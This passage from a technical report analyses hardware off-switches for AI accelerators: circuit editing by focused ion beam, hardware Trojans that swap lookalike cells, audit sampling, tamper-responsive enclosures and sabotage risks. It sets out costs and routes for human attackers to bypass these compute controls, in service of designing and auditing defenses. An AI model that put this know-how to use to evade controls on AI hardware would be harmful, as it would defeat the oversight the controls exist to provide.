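The designer could also keep the total at 0.5% by building 2,000 of these larger blocks instead of 10,000 small ones. If failures are independent, the two chips are equally hard to attack when

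*q*<sub>large</sub><sup>2,000</sup> = *q*<sub>small</sub><sup>10,000</sup>

If the attack gets past a small block 99.9% of the time, the larger block only has to reduce that to 99.5%. Any worthwhile fault defense should do better than this. The larger blocks would also be better protected against shared weaknesses, which extra copies don't prevent. 2,000 blocks would still be enough to put ten in each of an H100's 132 cores and nearly 700 on the paths they share.

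## Can the circuit itself be altered, before or after the chip is sold?

An attacker who can't obtain a license or disrupt the license check can try to change the circuit. On a finished chip, that means cutting or adding connections so that, for example, a block always behaves as though it had allowance left. Unlike a glitch, the change is permanent, so the block never needs another license. Someone at the design firm or the factory could also make the change before the chips are finished and affect every chip.

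### Why laboratories edit finished chips

Chip makers use circuit editing to debug prototypes. Simulations miss some wiring mistakes and logic errors, and the factory takes weeks or months to deliver corrected chips. In the meantime, according to *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), engineers can use a focused ion beam, a fine stream of charged atoms, to uncover buried wiring and change it. They then test the correction on a working chip. Livengood, Tan and colleagues recall in *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* (2011) that when Intel introduced its 486 processor in April 1989, every processor running on stage had been edited this way and would not have worked otherwise.

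EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) reports that an edit costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and takes a few hours, while new wafers cost $5 million to $10 million and take six to eight weeks. A laboratory can also repeat a proven edit on hundreds of chips. These figures come from a company that sells the service, and they describe corrections to prototypes, which need far fewer edits per chip than an attack on thousands of blocks.

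### Reaching a single wire

Petrie argues that AI accelerators have features too small for most common editing tools to resolve, at least on processes below about 7 nanometers. For this, Petrie cites *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016), which concerns 14-nanometer chips.

Process names such as "5-nanometer" are trade labels that no longer give the size of anything on the chip. On a 5-nanometer chip, the most closely spaced wires are about 30 nanometers apart, center to center. Livengood and colleagues reported in 2011 that the beam could already be less than 7 nanometers wide. The hole it digs to reach a wire is the bigger problem, because such holes have historically been three to four times as wide as a chip's smallest features. EAG Laboratories gave 100 nanometers as the smallest hole width possible in 2020, enough to span about three of those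 wires. An edit aimed at one wire can therefore easily damage its neighbors.

EAG Laboratories nevertheless reported successful edits on 7-nanometer chips, but gave no success rate. It said edits were possible even on the most advanced chips if engineers could find a spot with enough clearance. An engineer repairing a prototype can often choose among several spots along a signal's path, but the designer of an authorization block can try to leave no spot with enough clearance.

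### Power wiring on the back

The layers of wiring also make the transistors hard to reach. Livengood and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to reach transistor signals from the front of a chip with ten or more of these layers. Laboratories usually thin the silicon and work from the back instead.

Newer processes obstruct that route by putting the power wiring on the back of the chip. All the leading-edge foundries plan to offer this at 2 nanometers and below, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. TSMC, which makes the H100, presented its version at the VLSI Symposium (2026) as a process for AI and high-performance computing, so the first chips with authorization blocks may have power wiring on the back anyway.

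If a chip has its power connections on the back, thinning that side would destroy them, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*. Anyone altering the circuit would then have to work from the front. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) predicts that most high-performance chips will have more than ten layers on that side, with most of the local wiring at the bottom. It proposes using simulations and the manufacturer's test data to find the best places for a hole. Thieves would not normally have that data, but a state that had helped design the chip might.

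This obstacle will probably shrink, because chip makers need access to find faults in their own products. In 2023, a magazine from the professional society ASM International reported no known alternative to working from the back. In November 2025, *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) described a new Intel procedure for locating faults in these chips. Locating a fault isn't the same as rewiring a circuit, but Thermo Fisher Scientific already offers an editing tool for leading-edge chips. Small features and buried wiring make each edit slower and riskier, but a defender shouldn't count on them to make editing impossible for as long as the chips are in use.

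### Making each block harder to edit

Petrie's plan to place the security transistors beside the essential logic helps even if most edits still succeed. If a chip needs 1,000 edits and one edit in a hundred causes damage, nearly every chip will be ruined. Designers would have to enforce the placement, because layout software arranges transistors for speed and area and might otherwise separate the security transistors from the essential logic.

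If a block has two counters that must agree, an attacker who locks one at a high value only stops the block. But if the comparison ends in a single wire that switches on the essential logic, the attacker can ignore both counters and alter that wire. Each counter should therefore control the essential logic separately, for example by enabling a different half of an adder. Bypassing 1,000 blocks would then take 2,000 edits instead of 1,000. If each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time, the share of chips that survive would fall from 37% to 14%.

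Some blocks could go where an ion beam can hardly reach. Petrie suggests putting them in the logic layers inside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the chips piled on top of one another beside an accelerator's processor. Chuan Zhang of Nvidia, summarizing an industry roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis in 2023, wrote that complex packages make it difficult to prepare one chip for analysis without damaging the others. However, a memory stack is a separate part, so an attacker might replace it with one that has no blocks. Replacing it would be difficult but would take far fewer operations than editing thousands of circuits, so the processor needs its own blocks too.

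### How much machine time an attack would take

The number of blocks matters most for an attack on many chips. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 edits per chip, each edit takes one hour on one machine, and the attacker wants 10,000 chips:

1,000 × 1 hour × 10,000 = 10 million machine-hours ≈ 1,140 machine-years

The table shows how the result changes if fewer edits are enough. It assumes that the machines run around the clock and that no edit ruins a chip, both of which favor the attacker.

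| Edits per chip | Machine-hours for 10,000 chips | Machine-years | Time with 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1,140 | 23 years |
| 100 | 1 million | 114 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 100,000 | 11 | 12 weeks |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 8 days |

In the first row, a project with $1 billion could spend at most $100 per machine-hour, even if it had no other costs. EAG Laboratories' prices suggest that an hour usually costs more than that. In the second row, the project could spend $1,000 per machine-hour, which might well be enough. The attacker may also want fewer chips. For 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, the work in the first row falls to 228 machine-years, or under five years with 50 machines.

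Some layouts would require far more edits. With 75 blocks in each of 132 cores and another 1,000 on shared paths, an attacker would need 10,900 edits to free the whole chip. Freeing half the cores would take 5,950 edits, or eight months of work on one machine.

These totals assume that every block needs its own edit. If the blocks share a signal that can override them all, such as one that puts them into a factory test mode, a single edit could unlock the chip, and the last row of the table would apply. Auditors should look for any wire whose alteration would unlock many blocks. They could simulate fixing each shared wire at 0 or 1, much as manufacturers already do when they plan tests for broken wires. Checking combinations of wires takes longer, but auditors could at least check pairs of the most widely shared wires.

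Better planning might also reduce the number of edits. At an industry meeting reported in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025), specialists discussed using AI to simulate possible edits and choose those that least affect the chip's performance. They expected such a tool to need confidential circuit data that perhaps only design firms could provide. Keeping the layout secret makes the attacker's research more expensive, but once someone leaks or reconstructs the layout, the same editing plan works for every chip of that design. One participant stressed that laboratories should tell users how an edit has changed a chip's electrical properties. After a thousand edits, such changes could slow the chip or make it unreliable, even if every edit had worked.

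### Changes made before the sale

A change made during design or manufacture avoids nearly all this work, which is why Ansari considers it the more serious threat from states. A malicious change hidden in a circuit is called a hardware Trojan. Having thousands of blocks offers little protection against a Trojan, because a layout file can store a single master copy of a repeated circuit along with a list of positions. An attacker who alters the master then alters every block. If the chip has four kinds of block, the attacker has to alter four masters.

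A crude change, such as making the blocks work without a license, would be obvious to the first tester who ran an unlicensed chip. An attacker would do better to weaken the random number generator, add a second public key or hide a trigger that unlocks the blocks only on command. The second key and the trigger need extra circuitry, so auditors would have more to find.

Even honest designers could produce a corrupted chip if someone had tampered with their software. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examines the programs that turn circuit code into a layout and the outside components they use. It identifies 717 possible attacks and rates 60 highly feasible. The 717 are combinations from a classification scheme, and the researchers carried out only three, all on open-source design tools. Large chip firms rely mainly on commercial tools, but these also contain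 open-source components.

Petrie proposes an audit to counter these threats. Reviewers would first examine the final design, then take apart a sample of manufactured chips and compare microscope images of them with that design.

The review has to come first because imaging can only show whether a chip matches its design files, and if an attacker has altered those files, the altered chip will match them. Reviewers would need to read the circuit code and confirm that the layout performs the same functions. They should use checking software from a different source than the designers', since Hashmat and colleagues warn that a compromised tool could miss the changes it is supposed to find.

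### How many chips to take apart

If a share *f* of the chips is altered and auditors pick *n* chips at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of chips are altered and 300 are sampled, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The next table gives the sample size needed for the same chance when the share of altered chips is different.

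| Share of chips altered | Chips to sample |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A change to a whole production run is the easiest to sample, because every chip has it. An attacker who altered only 1% of a million chips would still have 10,000, enough to meet Petrie's threshold. But a factory prints chips with masks, so it would have to switch to a second set of masks for those chips. Auditors could look for such a switch by sampling every batch of wafers. In both cases, the auditors have to choose the chips themselves, after manufacture, or the factory could give them unaltered ones.

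Auditors destroy the chips they examine. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, a sample of 300 would cost $9 million, which is affordable when the fleet has a million chips worth $30 billion.

### What the microscope can miss

Inspecting a sample that includes an altered chip can reveal the alteration only if it shows up in the images. The best public test of whether alterations show up is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips from different manufacturing processes. One team introduced ten differences between each chip and its design. The other team had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

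*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, explains that the researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they changed the design files instead. Each chip then differed from its file as if a factory had tampered with the chip. The researchers changed standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine to make a chip. In some places the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and in others it had a different cell from the one in the file. The team searching for the changes removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the file.

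| Process | Cells in the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Area examined | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. The result is encouraging for audits of small chips, but an accelerator is far larger and uses a much finer process.

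At the rate for the 28-nanometer chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an H100, which has an area of 814 mm². Imaging 300 H100s would take over 1,000 machine-years. Finer features would require more detailed images and so more time, though Ruhr University Bochum notes that some microscopes are designed specifically for imaging chips. At the same false-alarm rate, software would also wrongly flag about 245,000 cells on a chip with a billion cells.

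Auditors could save time by imaging one chip completely, to look for changes that affect the whole production run, and imaging only the authorization blocks on the others. If the blocks take up 0.5% of the area, each of the other chips would take about 150 hours, or about five machine-years for 300 chips. However, an attacker who altered only a few chips could add a path around the blocks in an area that auditors had imaged on just one chip.

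Better software has already improved detection. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the vertical connections between layers. Their method found all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

The original test used randomly chosen changes, whereas an attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all cells with the same width but different functions. On the 28-nanometer chip, five pairs of cells had identical patterns of vias. The 40- and 90-nanometer chips each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometer chip had some pairs with nearly identical patterns. In most of the matching pairs, one cell's output is the opposite of the other's.

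Swapping such cells can defeat a security check. In two layouts of a small open-source processor, the researchers exchanged only two or three cells, and the processor then treated every program as fully privileged. They tested this only in designs, not in manufactured chips. An authorization block's halting logic is similarly simple, so a few swaps might be enough to defeat it too. But ordinary testing would probably expose a block that never halted, and Dorschel and colleagues expect a Trojan with a hidden trigger to need significantly more swaps.

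If a change is invisible in the images, it is invisible on every chip, and a larger sample won't help. Let *v* be the chance that the attacker's change is of a kind that the auditors can see. The chance of discovering it is then

*v* × (1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

If *v* is 70%, the share of alterations found on the 28-nanometer chip, and 1% of chips are altered, sampling 300 chips gives a 67% chance of discovery. Sampling 3,000 raises this only to 70%. After the first few hundred chips, auditors would gain more from better images than from a larger sample.

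Designers can remove some of these hiding places in advance. Dorschel and colleagues recommend testing each cell library for lookalikes and keeping those cells out of security-critical circuits, which they expect to have little effect on area or speed. Another layout defense, *T-TER* (2019), surrounds critical wires with guard wires so that a factory can't attach extra circuits to them without leaving evidence. It doesn't protect against the swaps, which leave the wiring unchanged.

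Neither measure stops an attacker who can change the manufacturing process. A factory can alter how a transistor behaves by changing the impurities in its silicon, and the change isn't obvious in ordinary images. Special microscope techniques can reveal it, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to apply across a whole chip. Auditors could use them on only a few blocks of each kind, since an attacker who wanted to unlock the whole chip would have to alter nearly every block.

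## What does a sealed enclosure add?

Circuit editing and many kinds of fault injection require an attacker to bring tools close to the chip. A secure enclosure is a barrier around the hardware that keeps those tools out, reveals a break-in afterward, or disables the chip when it detects one. Petrie lists enclosures among the defenses for authorization blocks but doesn't say how to build one. Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures in far more detail for the flexHEG, a sealed device in which a second processor checks what an AI chip is doing.

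An enclosure makes some attacks much more expensive and others hardly more expensive at all. Suppose that opening one costs $10,000 per attempt and works 80% of the time, and that a failed attempt ruins a $30,000 chip. In the cost model for attacks on many chips, each opened enclosure then adds

$10,000 / 0.8 + $30,000 × (1 / 0.8 − 1) = $20,000

to the cost of a chip. The table applies this to three attacks on 10,000 chips, each with the same assumed research cost of $50 million.

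| Attack | Cost per exposed chip | Cost per enclosed chip | Total, exposed | Total, enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses signed with a stolen key | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $50 million | $50 million |
| A copied disturbance, applied at close range | $100 | $20,100 | $51 million | $251 million |
| Circuit editing that works half the time | $130,000 | $170,000 | $1.35 billion | $1.75 billion |

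The enclosure doesn't protect against a stolen key, because a forged license arrives through the same cable as a genuine one. It adds about 30% to the cost of circuit editing, which was already expensive. But it makes the cheap attack, disturbing the chip, 200 times as expensive. This matters because having thousands of identical authorization blocks protects least against disturbances that reach the whole chip. If fewer than about one in three attempts to open the enclosure succeeded, a project with $1 billion couldn't afford even to disturb the chip.

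### One guarded processor or thousands of blocks

In a flexHEG, the AI chip and its memory share an enclosure with the second processor, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read data and instructions passing in either direction and encrypt whatever leaves. It can sign statements about the chip's work, for example that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation. It can also enforce rules, such as a license requirement for the chip. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 cores on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

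An authorization block only counts operations, and its circuit is fixed, whereas a guarantee processor can accept new rules and security fixes.

The flexHEG could also arrive sooner, since engineers could add it to existing accelerators, perhaps by replacing the network interface controller that connects each one to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne think a retrofitted version could be in use within two to four years if integration goes smoothly. They estimate that accelerators with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development.

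The drawback is that security depends heavily on the perimeter. An attacker who opens the enclosure and bypasses a retrofitted guarantee processor has an ordinary accelerator, whereas on a chip with authorization blocks the same attacker would still have thousands of circuits to defeat. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, but this mainly guards against a backdoor in one of them, since an attacker inside the enclosure could attack all three.

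The guarantee processor also holds a private key, and anyone who extracts it can sign false statements in that device's name. The main authorization block stores no secret, so an enclosure around it only has to keep tools out.

A manufacturer could combine the designs by putting a chip with authorization blocks in a flexHEG enclosure. The guarantee processor would check the chip's work, and the blocks would still limit the chip's use if someone broke into the enclosure.

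### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The usual tamper detector is a conductive mesh. A thin conductor winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls, leaving no gap wide enough for a tool. A monitoring circuit measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, and cutting or displacing the conductor changes the reading.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that uses radio waves to monitor the space inside an enclosure. A transmitter and a receiver record a "fingerprint" of how the waves travel through the enclosure, and the system raises an alarm when a new measurement differs greatly from that fingerprint.

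 According to Petrie and Aarne, tests of the prototype have so far used only metal probes, so its response to other materials is unknown.

Some attacks don't require making a hole in the enclosure, so Petrie and Aarne add sensors for radiation, laser light, voltage glitches, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. They would let several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one part. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the detectors also check one another, which would make it harder to study and defeat them one at a time. But when any sensor can raise the alarm alone, false alarms add up, and ten equally reliable sensors produce about ten times as many as one.

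An enclosure can also protect a secret without power. Small manufacturing differences give each mesh different electrical properties, and a circuit can turn measurements of them into a cryptographic key. This makes the enclosure a physical unclonable function (PUF). The device derives the key again at each start, so it doesn't store the key while it is off. If someone drills through the mesh during that time, the measurements no longer give the same key, and data encrypted with the original key stays unreadable.

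The key is more exposed once the device is running, because it has to pass through ordinary wires and registers that an attacker might probe. Petrie and Aarne would place those parts where nobody can reach them without first damaging the mesh. Deriving the key may also take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas active sensors can respond within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a circuit that derives the key, then switches to continuous monitoring and deletes the key if it detects tampering.

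### When evidence of tampering is enough

A tamper-evident enclosure works only if somebody inspects it, so it is useful against adversaries who want to hide their tampering. Defending against thieves and openly defiant states calls for a tamper-responsive enclosure.

Evidence of tampering is easier to provide, because a tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and data centers already have many of the necessary cameras. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and that the result could be deployed in one to three years.

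Inspection seals are supposed to show whether someone has opened a container, but they have a poor reputation. Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, though they doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data center's accelerators unnoticed. As with sampled chips, checking more seals helps only if the attack leaves a visible trace.

### What the response has to destroy

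The simplest response to tampering is to erase keys. This protects model weights and stops an attacker from signing false statements with a stolen key, but it may not stop anyone from using the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the processor needs to start, as some commercial security modules do. The chip then can't decrypt its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker who obtains one working copy of that firmware can use it on every captured device, and that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Calibration data unique to each chip would be harder to replace, unless the attacker also obtained the procedure for producing it.

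Erasing keys achieves even less on a chip with authorization blocks, because the main block has no secret to erase. Making the blocks refuse all future licenses wouldn't help much either, because a thief who plans to edit the circuit doesn't expect to receive a license. The tamper response has to damage something the chip still needs after the attacker has bypassed every block.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. Designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses across the chip and make its ordinary functions depend on their settings, so that writing them all at once would ruin the chip. An attacker would then have to make repairs in many places, much as with the authorization blocks, but designers would have to build the antifuses into the chip from the start. Capacitors that release a damaging voltage would be easier to add to existing hardware. A layer of nanothermite,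 a material that releases intense heat, is more experimental.

Florentine F (2025), in the talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, tested explosives as a response to tampering. Several of the eight tests destroyed the processor, but three were ineffective or unclear. Florentine F also acknowledged that such a product would need permits, trained staff, safe disposal and approval for transport, which makes it an unlikely choice for a working data center.

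A destructive response also makes failed attempts expensive. In the example above, an attacker who could break open enclosures without risking the chips would pay at most $12,500 per opening instead of $20,000, and perhaps only the cost of cutting through a metal box.

### Heat, cables and batteries

Most existing research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and other low-power devices. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, as much as a small electric heater, and the enclosure has to release that heat while still keeping tools out.

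One option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer must then be extremely thin or conduct heat very well. A tenth of a millimeter of ordinary plastic film shows the difficulty. With a conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter per degree and 1,600 mm² of silicon, the temperature difference across the film would be

(1,200 × 0.0001) / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C

which would destroy the chip. A layer that conducted heat a hundred times better would add less than 4 °C.

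The enclosure can instead surround both the chip and its cooler. With air cooling, removing 1,200 watts takes about 50 liters of air a second if the air warms by 20 °C. At five meters a second, that flow needs an inlet and an outlet of about 100 cm² each, large enough for a hand. Water that warms by 10 °C needs to flow at only 1.7 liters a minute, which a pipe 6 millimeters wide can carry. Liquid cooling therefore makes an enclosure much easier to protect.

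Petrie and Aarne suggest covering air openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct path, and using radio sensing to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside, so that no coolant crosses the boundary. However, any pump inside the enclosure would be another part that could fail where nobody can reach it.

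Power and data cables also have to cross the enclosure's boundary. An attacker can try to disturb the chip through its power cable without opening the enclosure, so the enclosure needs voltage sensors and filters inside.

Active sensors need a battery to keep working while the device is unplugged, in a warehouse or on a truck. They need little energy. A circuit that drew 100 microwatts would use about 4.4 watt-hours in five years, roughly what two AA batteries hold. It is harder to decide how the enclosure should respond when the battery fails. If it does nothing, an attacker can wait for the battery to run down. If it treats a flat battery as tampering, an owner can lose a chip by leaving it in storage too long. O'Gara and colleagues propose layers of batteries. When an outer battery fails, an inner one triggers the tamper response only after a delay long enough for maintenance.

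### Repairs, false alarms and the size of the box

Once a manufacturer seals an enclosure, it is safest never to open it again, but accelerators break down. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. If 78% of all the interruptions had required an accelerator repair, the annual repair rate would have been about 15% per accelerator. The true rate is probably much lower, because a restart clears many faults and others occur elsewhere in the server. The table shows the chance that a sealed unit needs at least one repair within a year, at the 15% rate and at an assumed rate of 2%.

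| Sealed unit | Accelerators inside | At 2% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single accelerator | 1 | 2% | 15% |
| Tray | 4 | 8% | 48% |
| Rack (Nvidia's NVL72) | 72 | 77% | Near certain |

An owner could leave broken accelerators in place and rely on spares. If 2% of accelerators fail each year, eight spares in a rack of 72 would be enough for four years in about nine racks out of ten. Petrie and Aarne expect relying on spares to be easier in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failure disrupts the routes between its neighbors.

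Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. They also need less encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take the equivalent of 11% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting only the fast links between accelerators would take about 3%, and encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. A rack-sized enclosure could leave the first two kinds of traffic unencrypted. Newer hardware may reduce this advantage. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the start of 2026, already encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors, according to VentureBeat. Authorization blocks don't need any of this encryption, because they are designed on the assumption that nothing outside them can be trusted.

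The disadvantage of a large enclosure is that one successful opening exposes everything inside. If opening a rack also cost $10,000 and worked 80% of the time, the added cost would fall from $20,000 to about $7,700 per chip. Nearly all of the remaining cost would come from racks destroyed in failed attempts.

False alarms matter most when the response is destructive. If each of 100,000 separately sealed chips had one false alarm a century, the owner would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million, or 1% of the fleet. Over five years the loss would reach about 5%, compared with the 1% to 2% that Petrie and Aarne consider an acceptable added cost in ordinary circumstances. One false alarm per chip every thousand years would be much easier to accept.

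With a tamper-evident enclosure, a false alarm leads only to an inspection, but false alarms can still hide a real attack. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that a covert adversary may pass off real tampering as a malfunction, while an inspector who treats every malfunction as cheating could destroy the agreement. If there were about 1,000 false alarms a year, the total would typically vary by about 30 by chance, so a few dozen real break-ins would not stand out. Inspectors would have to examine the devices to find them.

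### Making the building the enclosure

The whole data center can serve as the enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident security cameras that outside parties can access. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the building, so that inspectors could check it against the work the owner had declared. Their system doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, but it assumes that someone physically monitors the facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also requires guards, access controls and inspections.

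The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded rack enclosures and controlled entrances to protect valuable AI models from outsiders. But an off-switch may have to withstand the data center's own operator, who controls the doors and can order the guards to stand aside. Building security also can't protect a chip once it has been stolen, so only an enclosure that travels with the hardware helps in that case.

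### The record of sealed devices

The closest existing products are cryptographic coprocessors, small computers that protect keys for banks and governments. FIPS 140, a US government standard, rates such devices from level 1 to level 4. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold the only four devices with a level 4 rating, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, by exploiting its software, without having to open the enclosure. A flaw in how an authorization block reads licenses could be just as easy to exploit from outside.

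Ordinary servers have much weaker physical protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) discusses attacks from that year in which researchers used cheap hardware on a server's memory connection to defeat the protected computing modes of Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that such physical access was out of scope.

At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to bring stronger protection to AI servers. In a recruitment post, jonathan h writes that its enclosures prevent nanometer-scale changes to AI chips and stop attackers from disabling the chips' governance mechanisms. An undated team profile on PL Network mentions demonstrations of prototype tamper-proof computing hardware. Neither source gives test results, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent attack test of an enclosure around a working AI server.

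Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. For an off-switch, that cost matters more than whether a laboratory can open one enclosure. Opening 100,000 enclosures would cost a state $2 billion at $20,000 per chip, but $37 billion at $370,000 per chip, the figure if only one attempt in ten succeeded.

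## Can the off-switch be turned against the chip's lawful owner?

An attacker may be able to stop a chip by disrupting just one of its authorization blocks, whereas running it without permission requires defeating nearly all of them. Petrie's second security goal is therefore that nobody should be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work, secretly send data out of a chip or corrupt its results.

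Protecting the lawful owner from sabotage conflicts with preventing unauthorized use. Petrie observes that a cyber defender usually has to win every time while an attacker has to win only once, and that thousands of authorization blocks reverse this, so that the attacker has to win every time. But the blocks make sabotage easier, because the failure of any one of them could stop the chip. Shorter licenses, more sensitive detectors and extra signatures also make unauthorized use harder, but each could also make a lawfully used chip halt.

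### When a block locks by mistake

Suppose each of a chip's 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly locking for good at some point in the chip's life, and that any locked block disables the chip. The share of chips lost is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1%

In a fleet of a million chips at $30,000 each, a 1% loss would be 10,000 chips worth $300 million. Cutting the loss to 0.01% would require a failure rate of one in 100 million for each block.

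Petrie expects designers to control such flaws with the techniques they already use for the other ready-made circuits in a chip. Factory tests would find blocks that never worked, and the manufacturer could switch off the affected core, as it does with other defects. These tests help less with blocks that fail after years of heat and use.

The owner would lose much less if the chip could keep working without its failed parts. In a chip with 75 blocks in each of 132 cores and another 1,000 on shared paths, a locked block inside a core would disable under 1% of the chip's arithmetic. Only a failure on a shared path would stop the whole chip, which would happen to about 0.1% of chips. But if the whole chip had to stop when any core locked, to keep an attacker from unlocking it one core at a time, the share of chips that stop would return to about 1%.

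These calculations assume that blocks fail independently, but a design mistake would affect every block. For instance, a 48-bit allowance counter can hold about 78 hours of work at a billion operations a second. If an owner loaded two 48-hour licenses, a circuit that didn't check for overflow would roll over like a car's odometer and leave about 18 hours instead of 96. Careful testing should catch a mistake this simple, but a subtler one could get past it, and nobody could patch a hardwired block.

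### Defenses that act on suspicion

Petrie's glitch detectors, which reset a block's allowance, have to react to small disturbances to be useful. But power in a data center is never perfectly steady, and it fluctuates more when thousands of chips start and finish calculations together.

If each detector gave one false alarm in 10,000 years, a chip with 10,000 detectors would have about one a year. A training run on 16,000 such chips would have one every 33 minutes, about five times the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. To limit false alarms to one a week across the run, each detector could give only one in about three million years. A real voltage dip would probably set off many detectors together, so there might be fewer interruptions, but each would stop more of the chip.

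A saboteur could also set off alarms by interfering with the building's power supply, or perhaps by running software that makes the chips' power use swing sharply.

The owner can recover from a reset by asking for a new license, but can't recover a chip that its enclosure has destroyed. The authorizer could reduce the damage further by replacing lost licenses within minutes. But a chip whose detectors keep going off may have a bad power supply or may be under attack, and an authorizer that always replaces licenses without checking the cause helps the attacker.

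Blocks could instead reset only after two alarms within a minute, which would remove almost all random false alarms. But an attacker who needed 9,800 attempts to unlock a chip could space them just over a minute apart and finish in a week without causing a reset.

### Lost keys

If someone destroyed the authorizer's private keys, every chip that depended on them would stop permanently once its allowance ran out, because the authorizer can't replace the public keys hardwired into the chips. If a million chips relied on a single key, destroying it would disable $30 billion of hardware.

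Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places, each with hardware security modules and strong physical protection. But each complete backup is another copy that an attacker could steal. Encryption helps only if the authorizer keeps the decryption key elsewhere, and that key can also be lost.

Dividing the key into shares protects against both dangers. If the authorizer needs any *k* of *n* shares to sign, a thief has to steal *k* shares and a saboteur has to destroy *n* − *k* + 1. The table assumes that each copy or share has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being destroyed in a year, and that all these events are independent.

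| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three complete copies | 14% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three shares | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five of five shares | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring every share makes theft almost impossible, but it leaves the whole fleet dependent on the most careless holder.

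### Cut connections

An attacker who can't reach the keys might cut the link between the chips and the authorizer. Petrie's multi-day licenses would give the owner time to repair the link, use a satellite connection or carry the messages on a storage device. The nonces for 16,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take up 2.6 gigabytes and the signatures about 10, so both would fit on a memory stick. The chips would have to stay powered while the courier traveled, because restarting them produces new nonces.

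Long licenses don't help if the power fails along with the network, because the chips lose their allowances. A storm or deliberate attack that took down both would leave a data center unable to restart until the authorization messages got through.

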